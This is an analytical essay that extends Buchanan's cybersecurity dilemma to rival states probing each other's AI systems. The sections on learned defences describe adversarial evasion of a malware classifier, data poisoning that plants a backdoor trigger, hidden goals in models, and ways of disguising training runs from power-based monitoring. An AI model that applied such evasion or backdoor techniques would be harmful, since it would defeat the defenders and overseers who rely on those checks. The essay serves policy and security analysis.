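# The Cybersecurity Dilemma in AI: When Inspecting a Rival System Requires the Access Needed to Subvert It

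## The security dilemma and Buchanan's argument about defensive hacking

The cybersecurity dilemma arises in international politics when states break into each other's computer networks to protect themselves. A state may enter a rival's network only to find out what the rival is planning, but a rival that discovers the intrusion has little way to tell this from preparation for an attack. The political scientist Ben Buchanan named the problem in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). It may also arise with artificial intelligence. Governments and companies that build powerful AI systems have reasons to want to know what their rivals' systems can do, and one way to find out is to probe them, which means examining them from the inside without permission. An intruder with enough access to inspect a system may also have enough to change it.

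Buchanan's argument is a special case of an older one about armies and navies.

### The security dilemma

*Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) introduced the term "security dilemma". Herz thought that for most of recorded history, groups had lived side by side and dealt with each other under no higher authority. Each group worries that another will attack, subjugate or destroy it, so it gathers power to protect itself from the others. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn. This competition can start and continue without greed or cruelty, because no group can ever feel entirely safe.

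The most influential modern version of the idea comes from Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which argues that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis contrasted this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts, cut their trade and isolate their colonies, whatever Britain intended. Promises could not remove this threat, because a government cannot bind its successors, and a state that is content today may have the same fleet under different leaders in ten years.

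Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on how well an observer can tell defensive measures from offensive ones, which is called distinguishability. He divided the first factor into two questions. Does it take more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar the other side spends on attack? With the forces both sides already have, is it better to strike or to wait? If attack is cheaper, arms races follow, and if striking first is better, a crisis can easily become a war. On distinguishability, forts are easy to identify as defensive because they cannot move, but tanks are hard to classify. Jervis considered distinguishability more fundamental than the balance between attack and defence. He argued that an advantage for defence only softens the dilemma, whereas a clear difference between defensive and offensive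 postures nearly abolishes it, because each state can then arm itself without threatening anyone.

Putting the two together gives four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive postures look alike | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma operates, but states can often all be secure enough at once. Most of history comes closest to this. |
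| Defensive and offensive postures look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. What a state builds gives warning of what it intends. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms. |

Leaders' beliefs about these conditions matter as well as the facts. By 1914 trenches and machine guns had given defence an overwhelming advantage, but Europe's leaders thought offence had the advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations. They therefore acted as though they were in the doubly dangerous world. Jervis thought they could have had the doubly stable one if they had understood the technology they already had.

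One of his nuclear examples is close to hacking. He considered submarine-launched missiles defensive because they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and could not help find the other side's submarines. The technology for hunting submarines was the threat. But a peaceful state that gave up research into that technology to show good faith could not be confident that its own submarines were safe, because it would no longer know what a hunter might be able to do. The research it needed for reassurance would also frighten its rival. Buchanan makes a similar claim about networks, but there much of the research has to happen inside the rival's systems.

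### Attack options need early intrusion

Buchanan rests his case on three claims, which he calls pillars. A state that wants the option of a serious cyber attack must break into the target's systems well beforehand. A state that wants only to defend itself also benefits from breaking into other states' systems. The target of a break-in will feel threatened whatever the intruder's motive.

In a short summary of *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan explains that attackers who want to do significant, targeted damage to a network usually have to get into it first, learn how it is built, and write code to suit it, which they sometimes test on a replica. The resulting code is hard to use against any other target. An army, by contrast, can build a missile and prepare its launch without entering enemy territory. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*, a LessWrong post that goes through the book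 premise by premise, lists the stages of an attack as choosing a target, developing tools, getting authorisation, entering the system, setting up a channel to control the implanted code, moving on to other machines, triggering the payload and confirming the result. The whole sequence can take a very long time, and success at one stage does little to speed up the next because the intruders have to reorient themselves. A government that waits for a crisis before starting will therefore have no such attack ready in time.

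Rebecca Slayton disputes part of this in a round of reviews by Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018), *Roundtable 10-6*, which also includes a reply from Buchanan. She points out that footholds do not last forever. They are hard to maintain in a system with no internet connection, the risk of discovery grows with time, and the target may change its machines at any time in a way that makes the intruders' code useless. She concludes that cyber operations may speed up towards the end after all, much as conventional ones do. Buchanan's main claim seems to survive this, because if footholds decay, a state that wants to be able to use them at any time has to keep renewing them, and so will break in more often.

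The best-documented example is Nitro Zeus, an American plan for a cyber attack on Iran. Mazetti and Sanger (2016), in *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict*, reconstructed the plan from interviews with people involved. It originated under George W. Bush and grew in 2009 and 2010, when officials under Barack Obama feared that diplomacy over Iran's nuclear programme would fail, or that Israel would strike and draw the United States into the fighting. The attack would have disabled Iran's air defences, communications and crucial parts of its power grid. At its height, the planning involved thousands of military and intelligence staff and cost tens of millions of dollars.

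Buchanan is concerned with the work these people did before any order to attack. They placed implants, pieces of hidden code, in Iranian computer networks. The plan required Tailored Access Operations, the National Security Agency (NSA) unit that breaks into foreign systems, to enter a vast number of networks and stay there. The same implants could monitor what Iran was doing and, if the president ordered it, attack. American intelligence agencies also prepared a narrower covert operation to put a computer worm into Fordo, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. The planners admitted that they had only a rough understanding of how Iran's networks fitted together, which is another reason to enter them early and look.

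The United States shelved Nitro Zeus after Iran and six other nations reached a nuclear deal and carried it out. In *What Do We Do In the Aftermath of a Planned Cyberattack*, Lin (2016) asked what had become of the implants. He doubted that Washington had told Iran where they were. He thought it more likely that the Americans had erased them, and more likely still that they had left them in place. Lin was guessing, but his guess explains why the words "contingency plan" would do little to reassure a target. Even after the deal removed the reason for the intrusion, outsiders had no sign that the access had ended.

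Nitro Zeus documents an early intrusion, but because film-makers and journalists revealed it, the case does not show how Iran would have reacted to finding one. In an interview for Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar*, Buchanan could only ask whether the Iranians would have recognised a deterrent for later use or feared an attack and escalated.

### Defence gains from intrusion

Even if a state only wants to keep intruders out of its own networks, the best place to learn how is on its opponents' computers. It can look there for the machines they use to direct their operations, so that it can block traffic to and from those machines, and for samples of their malicious code, so that it can search its own systems for traces. It can also look for whom they mean to target next and which zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know about) they are about to use.

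Buchanan's main case comes from documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked. According to an excerpt from *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, the NSA's network defenders were contending with a group of Chinese hackers that the agency code-named BYZANTINE CANDOR, and they asked Tailored Access Operations for help. Its hackers first got into machines that the Chinese were using as staging posts and watched them at work from there. They then penetrated five of the computers from which the Chinese launched their operations, and found source code, new tools and information about future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials and data on employees of the government and its defence contractors. The Washington Free Beacon's report on the leaks dated the NSA's entry into one Chinese hacking machine to late October 2009 and linked the machine to the Chinese army's signals-intelligence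 department, the counterpart of the NSA.

This kind of intelligence feeds automated defences. By 2011 the NSA was using one such system to block 28 major categories of threat, and its defenders had stopped a Chinese intrusion aimed at four senior military leaders, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Buchanan does not trace that success to the five hacked computers, so it is unclear how much this break-in helped, but it is hard to doubt that it did, given what the NSA took. He also expects other countries to depend on break-ins more than the United States does. The Americans and their allies can watch a great deal of traffic from the core of the internet through partnerships with telecommunications companies, and Canada's agency alone had more than 200 sensors around the world. States without that access have to break into networks to collect similar intelligence.

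Another leaked document shows how hard it can be to call an intrusion defensive. In an internal newsletter, the NSA (2011) celebrated a case that began in July 2009, when analysts examining malicious files sent to Defense Department users found the address of a server that hackers in Asia were using to control a series of intrusions. Tailored Access Operations gained sustained collection on that server, which let the agency watch a Chinese operation against the United Nations and intercept some of the documents that the Chinese were stealing. The NSA's United Nations analysts produced three intelligence reports from the material. The agency was publicizing cooperation between its offensive and defensive sides to its own staff, so it had no reason to dwell on how the operation would look to Beijing or the UN. Within two years, a lead that came from protecting the Pentagon's users had turned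 into spying on a third party, and the NSA did not need any different access to do it.

Slayton, in Nye and colleagues, argues that Buchanan defines the dilemma too narrowly. His definition covers states that intrude to protect their own cybersecurity, but states also break in for the sake of their security in general. The United States and Israel entered the networks of Iran's enrichment facilities because they feared an Iranian bomb, which had little to do with the safety of their own computers. Slayton is right, and her correction widens the argument, because a rival's networks are a good place to investigate whatever a state fears about that rival.

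### Why the target feels threatened

A state could improve its conventional defences by stationing troops on a potential enemy's soil, where they would see an attack coming, but everyone would call that an invasion. Buchanan grants that a network intrusion is spying, which all nations know they all do. But he argues that this kind of spying is unusually close to attack.

In *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, a review of Buchanan's book, Kello (2017) observes that a state can follow an enemy's troop movements from a distance, but to assess the enemy's capabilities in cyberspace it has to work its way deep into the enemy's machines and remain there. A satellite cannot affect the tanks it photographs, whereas an intruder on a server can often tamper with it and may need no further access to do so. Buchanan's examples are the attacks that wiped computers at the oil company Aramco, at Sony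 and at the Sands casino company. These attacks were crude compared with a tailored operation, but they did real harm, and each required no more access than a defensive intrusion.

The contrast is less sharp with human spies. Buchanan groups human agents, flights and submarine voyages into foreign territory, and network intrusions together as "close access" collection, all of which can make the target wonder whether the intruder has come to collect information or to attack. Jon Lindsay, another reviewer in Nye and colleagues, remarks that a human agent can be a spy one day and a saboteur the next, but he thinks the problem is particularly acute in networks, where spies and saboteurs often use the same methods to get in. A network intruder also has other advantages over a human agent, such as being able to use one foothold to reach many more machines. An intruder can also break things by accident.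 Buchanan told Defense One about Snowden's claim that a failed espionage attempt had cut Syria off from the internet in 2012, though he added that the details were hard to confirm.

The victim also knows less than usual about its adversary. States have seldom trusted one another's intentions, but they traditionally had reliable information about one another's forces. Cyber capabilities are developed in secret and work only while they stay secret, so a state that discovers an intruder is unsure both what the intruder wants and what it can do.

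Buchanan cites two American scares of the 1990s as evidence that governments react to intrusions with alarm. In 1998 officials feared that a series of breaches in military computers, known as Solar Sunrise, was the prelude to a crippling attack by Saddam Hussein's hackers. The culprits were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old who had done it for fun. In Moonlight Maze, Russian spies broke into a wide range of unclassified American networks, and Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre told Congress that the country was in the middle of a cyber war. Neither episode led to fighting. Lindsay finds Buchanan's claims about early and defensive intrusion persuasive but doubts that intrusions lead to escalation as readily as Buchanan fears.

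The alarm is at least understandable, because Jervis wrote that weapons and strategies that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. An implant works only while nobody notices it, so a target that applied this rule would class every implant as a weapon. In the case of the five Chinese computers, the target would have been mistaken about the purpose.

### Why the usual remedies do little

Buchanan considers whether the methods rivals have used to live with the older security dilemma would work in cyberspace. One is to give defence the advantage, so that nobody feels pressed to strike first. He thinks this fails because policymakers, including President Obama, believe that attack has the advantage there.

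Slayton objects in Nye and colleagues that attack has no such general advantage. A network connected to the internet is much easier to enter than an isolated one in a hostile country, and well-run organisations can reduce the cost of defending themselves, so the balance depends on the particular pair of adversaries. She also finds it odd that a book which accepts the advantage of attack should list so many difficulties for the attacker and then recommend better defences. Buchanan replies that he agrees about pairs of adversaries and never meant to claim a systemic advantage. He argues that policymakers' beliefs drive a security dilemma, as they did in 1914. That is a good answer to Slayton, but it weakens the case for pessimism about remedies. A mistaken belief is easier to change than a fact about technology, so if the belief is doing the damage, better information would help. Buchanan accepts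 this, and says he wrote the book in the hope that awareness of the dilemma would help to disarm it.

Buchanan is more convincing when he argues that defensive and offensive intrusions are hard to distinguish. Two rivals cannot agree to allow defensive intrusions and ban offensive ones when the difference lies largely in the intruder's intent. Arms control is also difficult because it needs verification, and code has almost no mass and can be stored anywhere. A state cannot easily signal restraint, because its rival cannot see the covert operations it has decided not to run. If the state reveals a capability to prove that it is harmless, the rival can fix the vulnerability that the capability relied on. Some theorists hope that democracies will alarm each other less because they are more open. Buchanan answers that states' misplaced confidence in their own political systems could make matters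 worse. He adds that the two sides lack a settled status quo. States eventually came to share an understanding of what nuclear weapons and missile defences meant, but they have reached very little agreement about what hacking means.

Buchanan's own proposals are modest. He wants better baseline defences, more trust between the most capable pairs of states, and signals that require the sender to give something up. For instance, a government that finds a zero-day and reports it to the software's maker gives up a possible weapon, and others can see that it did.

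### Two objections

A commenter on *The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell* argued that a state that really wanted only defence could strengthen its own networks instead of entering other states'. The commenter suggested making companies liable for breaches, paying rewards for the discovery of flaws, and rewriting old code in safer programming languages. The post's author replied, interpreting the book, that attackers can choose where to strike, and that protecting everything costs so much that watching the attackers is better value. By this reasoning, a small organisation that can map its whole network might do best to defend only that, while a large state, with sprawling systems and millions of businesses to protect, has far more weak points than adversaries.

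Buchanan conceded to Defense One that if firewalls could stop every intrusion, the United States would have no need to break into Chinese networks to improve its defences, and offence and defence would be easy to tell apart. He thinks that is a long way off, but it means his claim about defensive intrusion depends on the state of technology and could in time stop being true. The claim may already be weaker than he allows, because according to his own book most successful intrusions exploit known flaws that defenders could in principle have patched. Still, even a well-defended state gains by learning about the attacks its defences would miss, which tend to come from the rivals it fears most. It may also still want to keep an attack of its own in reserve. Better defences would therefore reduce the number of defensive intrusions but not eliminate them.

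The other common complaint is that the book focuses almost entirely on states. Kello finds this strange because Buchanan recognises that private hackers can garble signals in a crisis, make attacks harder to attribute and make arms agreements harder to verify. Nina Kollars, in Nye and colleagues, argues that skilled people move in and out of government service, so the victim of an attack often cannot tell whether a state ordered it, encouraged it or merely profited from it. She mentions the Mirai attack of October 2016, then the largest of its kind, which hijacked household devices such as digital cameras and seems to have grown out of a quarrel over Minecraft players as customers. Kello and Kollars offer only examples, and they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Kello thinks private actors make the dilemma worse, while Kollars suspects they may calm it, since a government that cannot be sure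 another government is responsible has a reason to hold back.

Buchanan welcomes research on the subject but doubts that individual hackers rival states. Secret arrangements with telecommunications companies give the United States reach that no private hacker has. In 2015, China attacked the code-hosting site GitHub using its national censorship system, which only China could have built. He adds that large-scale hacking tools pass from states to individuals more often than the reverse.

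This deals with lone hackers better than with large companies, which appear in Buchanan's interview mainly as targets (private firms own 90 per cent of the American power grid). The gap is more serious for AI, because companies build and hold most of the leading systems. Herz's original account helps here because it covers groups and individuals as well as states, provided they have no authority above them. Two companies in the same country are subject to its courts and police, but companies in rival countries have very little authority above them both.

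### The parts of an AI system and the kinds of access

An intruder who wanted to probe an AI system could enter it at several points. The model weights are the learned numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how a trained model behaves. Anyone who copies the files that store them has the core of the model. The training data are the text, images and other material the model learned from. The code includes the programs that train the model, test it and deliver it to users. The machines that run this code are chips, storage and network equipment, usually in large data centres. Data, code and machines together make up the training pipeline, and an intruder who alters it can alter models that have not been trained yet.

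Inspection means examining such a system to learn what it is, what it can do or what it aims at. It normally happens with the owner's consent. An inspection carried out inside the system without that consent is a probe. Tampering is any unauthorised change to the system, its data or its infrastructure. It is sabotage if it makes the system less capable, and subversion if it makes the system serve the attacker's ends.

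Read access lets a person see a system's contents, and write access lets a person change them. Administrators can grant either permission without the other, but an intruder who takes over an administrator's account often gets both. For an AI model, black-box access means only sending inputs and seeing outputs, as any customer does. White-box access means reading the model's weights and the internal computations that produce its outputs.

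White-box access is a form of read access. An analyst with a copy of the weights can alter that copy without changing the model the rival is running. Someone who can slip documents into the training data has write access to one part of the pipeline but may not be able to see the weights.

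## The argument restated for AI systems

Wyatt Hoffman's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (2021) applied Buchanan's argument to machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's rules. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published the paper almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, and it focuses on learned systems that defend computer networks rather than on general-purpose models. Some of these systems sort files into malicious and harmless ones. Others learn what normal network activity looks like and raise an alarm when something departs from it. Hoffman also expected systems that would rearrange a network by themselves during an attack.

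He presented the study as a worst-case scenario and based it on two assumptions he did not try to prove. The first was that automated defences would work well enough for countries such as the United States and China to rely on them, and the second was that the weaknesses researchers had already found in learned models would persist.

### Why learned defences invite intrusion

To get past a learned defence, an attacker needs an input that the model will misclassify. How hard that is to find depends on what Hoffman calls "box knowledge", the attacker's knowledge of the model's parameters, architecture, training data and training methods. An attacker who knows all of these can treat the task as an optimisation problem and adjust a piece of malware until the model classifies it as harmless. Without any of this knowledge, the attacker has to build a substitute model, find an input that fools it,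 and hope that the same input fools the original. The attacker can also test the real system repeatedly, but the defender may notice. Hoffman's first proposition follows from this. Because a state's most important defences are not on sale, the surest way to acquire box knowledge may be to break into the place where the defender trains the model, long before any attack.

In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber showed how useful such knowledge can be. They used public information to work out how Cylance's antivirus product classified files, and found that it strongly associated certain character sequences with harmless files. When they added these sequences to 384 malicious files, the product classified 84 per cent as benign, often with high confidence. Cylance disputed the researchers' description of the trick as a "universal bypass" and said it had fixed the flaw soon after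 hearing of it. Because Skylight did not have to break into anything, the case is better evidence that inside knowledge is useful than that getting it requires intrusion. Hoffman answers that the targets states care about most will be less exposed than a commercial product.

An attacker can also create a flaw. In another experiment, researchers tampered with 1 per cent of a malware detector's training data so that it learned to treat a particular set of file features as a sign of harmlessness. Malicious files with those features then evaded detection 97 per cent of the time. This was data poisoning (placing material in training data to make the resulting model behave as the attacker wants), and it installed a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. Developers often train existing models further for their own purposes, so a backdoor in the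 original can pass into the new versions. An attacker using this method has to act before training ends, which may be years before the target has a working system.

Hoffman's other proposition concerns the defender, who cannot patch a learned model the way programmers patch ordinary software. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code rewrites it. A flaw in a learned model comes from the way the model generalises from its data, so the developer has to retrain it on examples of the attack, and retraining can change its judgements elsewhere. A developer can close a particular hole, as Cylance said it had, but may open another by doing so. Hoffman cites two machine learning researchers, Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, who likened the work to whack-a-mole, and a study that broke 13 defences which had seemed to withstand attackers who adapt. He also quotes a calculation by Sven Krasser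 of the security company CrowdStrike. If a detector catches 99 per cent of attempts, an attacker with 500 tries still has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting one through, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times is only about 0.007. (This treats the tries as independent, which a defender who learns from the early ones would try to prevent.)

Buchanan's case for defensive intrusion is stronger for AI systems, because a defender who cannot prepare for every attack gains a lot by knowing which one is coming. A defender who looks inside the attacker's network, or a third party's network where the attacker is already operating, may learn enough to retrain the model to withstand the expected attack, or to block the malware by conventional means instead.

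Hoffman considers two ways his assumptions about learned models could be wrong, and in both, at least one side still has a reason to break in. Machine learning security might mature as cryptography has since the 1990s. Defenders could then trust their models without spying on anyone, but attackers who could no longer find flaws in finished systems would have more reason to sabotage them during development. If learned defences instead stayed easy to fool, attackers would have no special need to break in early, but defenders would be more anxious to learn what attacks were coming.

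### From network defences to frontier systems

Applying this argument to frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, extends what Hoffman wrote. In his conclusion, he suggests that the incentive to spy on or sabotage a system's development might be just as strong in other strategic uses of AI. But the extension changes what the intruder is after. A rival cares about a malware detector because it can block an attack, but the rival may fear a frontier model itself, either because of what its owner could do with it or because it might act on aims that nobody intended.

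The extended argument has five premises.

1. Rivals have defensive reasons to learn about each other's AI systems, including what the systems can do, what they aim at and what safeguards they have.
2. Rivals cannot learn enough by observing from outside.
3. The access that would be enough also lets an intruder tamper with the system.
4. A target that discovers a probe cannot tell whether the intruder came to inspect or to tamper.
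5. The target therefore responds as it would to a threat.

If all five premises hold, two rivals that each want only reassurance will make each other less secure by seeking it. The argument needs every premise. For example, a government would have no defensive reason to break in if satellites could show it everything it wanted to know. If inspection required only access that could not harm the system, a discovered probe would cause little more than embarrassment.

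*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) supports premises 3 and 4 for computer networks in general, describing espionage campaigns as hard to tell from damaging ones and usually easy to convert into them. Because knowledge of a system's training data and algorithms helps an attacker, Hoffman would treat a threat to their secrecy as a threat to the soundness of the system itself, so even an intruder who only reads them may leave the owner less safe.

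### Reasons to look

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) identifies two fears that could lead a government to examine a rival's AI: that the rival will gain a strategic advantage, and that it will build a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. A government worried about strategic advantage mainly wants to know what the rival's system can do. A government worried about misalignment also wants to know about the system's goals and safeguards, and it has reason to ask even if the country building the system is friendly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that if a state let AI systems design their own successors with minimal human oversight, its allies would be right to be gravely concerned, since a loss of control would threaten them too. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments track AI progress abroad,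 both to judge overall risk and to notice when a rival is nearing a dangerous threshold.

Promises do little to calm either fear. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise to use a vastly superhuman AI only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia. A government's assurance that its system is under control is even less useful, because the government may sincerely believe it and be wrong. Jervis's naval powers did not have this problem, because they could be sure their ships would not act on their own.

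Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis expect governments to react more slowly than this suggests, arguing that powerful states may lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival that is racing ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spying on rivals' technology is an intelligence agency's job, even when the stakes are low, and that analysts in both Washington and Beijing understand what AI could mean for them. This is a convincing reason to expect espionage, which is all premise 1 requires, but a weaker reason to expect a government to go on to take riskier steps.

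Public evidence that rivals look is easier to find than evidence of why they look. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) describes a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the committee that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. Buchanan, who had served as the Biden White House's special adviser on AI, said that private companies had become a larger part of what counterintelligence must protect. But the hearing was mostly about theft. The witnesses said China wants American technology so that it can catch up, and they had an interest in more money and attention for counterintelligence. An agency that steals a model to copy it is not acting defensively in Buchanan's sense.

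In practice, the two motives are hard to separate. A thief who steals a model to copy it also learns what the rival has, and a government that expects to be at the mercy of whoever gets ahead will probably regard catching up as self-defence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the problem this creates for an American project to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain). Adversaries may keep pace if their espionage works, but if it fails, the project may provoke them to intervene militarily, so on this account they are more dangerous when they cannot see into the project.

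Premise 1 is weaker for companies. A company has commercial reasons to want a competitor's secrets, but it seldom fears that the competitor will attack it. The premise fits best where a company's models matter to its government's security, though the fear of attack is then the governments' rather than the companies'.

### What outsiders can see

Governments have several ways to watch a rival's AI industry without its permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence, and gives a way to evade each. For example, an owner can put a data centre underground, build it inside a power plant to mask its electricity use, or pay for its chips through shell corporations.

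Satellite images reveal a lot about large data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of data centres, puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Epoch's analysts worked out when each building started operating from details such as the coloured traces that moving cooling fans leave in an image, vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked in front. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so the analysts did not count it as fully running. By May its fans were turning. A local government announcement helped them date another building. They estimated the site's electrical power from its cooling equipment, then used that estimate and what they knew about Huawei's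 chips to estimate its computing power. None of these clues indicates what the chips are computing.

Other researchers recommend this kind of imagery because the alternatives are weaker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that permits and company publications cannot be relied on alone. Open sources also cover China poorly. Only three of the 86 sites in Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch's data, are Chinese, and Globaia attributes this to what open sources can verify rather than to where anyone is building.

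Smaller sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can usually detect a data centre of about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody has tried to hide it. A site that size needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that look out of place on a modest building. A site a tenth that size can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one a hundredth that size fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. The paper cites an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. This is a single study with only four small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it is plausible that the classifier missed those sites because they lacked distinctive cooling equipment.

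Deliberate concealment raises the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule it out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that the sea is a poor hiding place because large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and a data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building would be even easier to set up, because deliveries and staff are a normal sight at a factory.

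Counting chips is another approach, but the counts are rough. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner often does not establish where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of the country's AI computing power. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. The estimate also excludes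 computing power that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

Electricity use can show whether a site is training an AI model, as well as how large the site is. The chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results roughly once a second, so the power they draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Running a finished model for users (inference) produces no such rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detection method based on this difference. Overheating chips and congested connections make the training rhythm drift, so the method tracks a changing frequency instead of searching for a fixed one. In simulations it recognised at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time, as long as the operator was not hiding anything.

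An operator could disguise the rhythm by drastically varying the amount of work in each step. The strongest version hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent.

All of this evidence comes from simulated data centres. A more basic limitation is that monitoring from outside still requires somebody to attach a meter to the facility's power supply and keep it out of the operator's control. A rival could do that only with permission or by stealth, and secretly installing a meter would itself be a physical intrusion. Even a perfect meter would show only that a site's power use followed a pattern typical of training. Some other workloads produce a similar pattern, and the meter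 would not show what a model was learning.

Models that a rival has released are much easier to study. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and have white-box access without breaking in. If it sells access, a foreign government can pose as a customer and test what the model can do. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan described large campaigns of distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Anthropic attributes these campaigns to several Chinese labs. Chan thought they were serious but noted that distillation can improve a model only so far and does not fully explain the progress of Chinese labs. Customers can also lose their access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the US Commerce Department's decision in June 2026 to extend export controls to advanced AI models while allowing release to specific trusted partners.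 Controls like these reduce what a foreign rival can learn just by asking a model questions.

### What stays hidden

Algorithmic progress has no heat signature for a rival to detect. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models in December 2024 and January 2025, it said they had cost far less than leading American models, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* argues that there had been warning signs. Chinese media had been profiling the company since 2023, its home city of Hangzhou was subsidising computing for model developers, and private analysts had written about its abilities. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the autumn of 2024.

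The episode is therefore weaker evidence for premise 2 than it looks. American agencies could have learned from public sources that DeepSeek deserved attention, and they may have done so without the public knowing, since most of their work is classified. But they could have known that the company was serious without knowing that its next training method would cut costs sharply. DeepSeek's own staff were the people most likely to know that before the release.

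Unreleased models are also hidden from outside observers. *The Closing Window* warns that without more visibility into AI development, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. The warning is part of an argument for requiring developers to report to their own governments. If a government can know this little about companies under its own laws, a foreign government that relies on satellites and customs records will know even less.

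Goals may be hidden even in a model that anyone can use. In the malware experiment, a tester who didn't know the watermark would have had no obvious way to find the backdoor by submitting ordinary files, however many they tried. A foreign agency with a customer account would face the same difficulty with a model that misbehaved only in some rare circumstance. Inspecting the weights might not settle whether the model had hidden goals either, but a government worried about them would have reason to want more than black-box access.

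The best objection to premise 2 is that people can reveal what satellites cannot. An engineer at a lab may know which training method worked and what the unreleased model can do, and *The Manhattan Trap* points out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. The objection only partly succeeds. A former employee can inform a foreign government without giving it any access, but governments cannot count on one coming forward. An agent they recruit inside the lab is no longer an outside observer, and may have a password that lets him change the system as well as describe it.

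### The dispute over observability

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close. The threat works only if each side can tell how close the other is. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies the need for a level of progress that others can monitor and interrupt.

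In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubted that states could see rivals' AI progress well enough. He thought that chips, computing power and data centres might be poor guides to progress, since new algorithms, new architectures and better use of data could matter as much, citing DeepSeek as an example. A rival's intelligence agencies might also miss a breakthrough because it came too quickly or because they were struggling to cover so many labs and sites. Better espionage would help, but it would also raise tensions, because a spy who can follow a rival's progress can often steal the results.

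Arnold worried about mistakes in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service and conclude that it was rushing towards superintelligence. Or it might miss an important new architecture and fail to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered that poor visibility would be a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They were also more confident about what states can see. In their view, frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and security at most labs is remarkably lax. They added that, in most projections, fully automated AI research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react.

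Later evidence on data centres mostly favours them. Epoch estimates that Horinger has just 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. A rival probably could not hide a project on the largest scale. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing that dangerous capabilities require, and if that happens, sites small enough to hide will matter more.

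The disagreement about everything else is smaller than it seems, because both positions imply that watching from outside is not enough. Hendrycks and Khoja's confidence depends heavily on security being lax enough for spies to get in, and they do not argue that satellites can show how capable a model is. Arnold fears that states will see too little even with spies.

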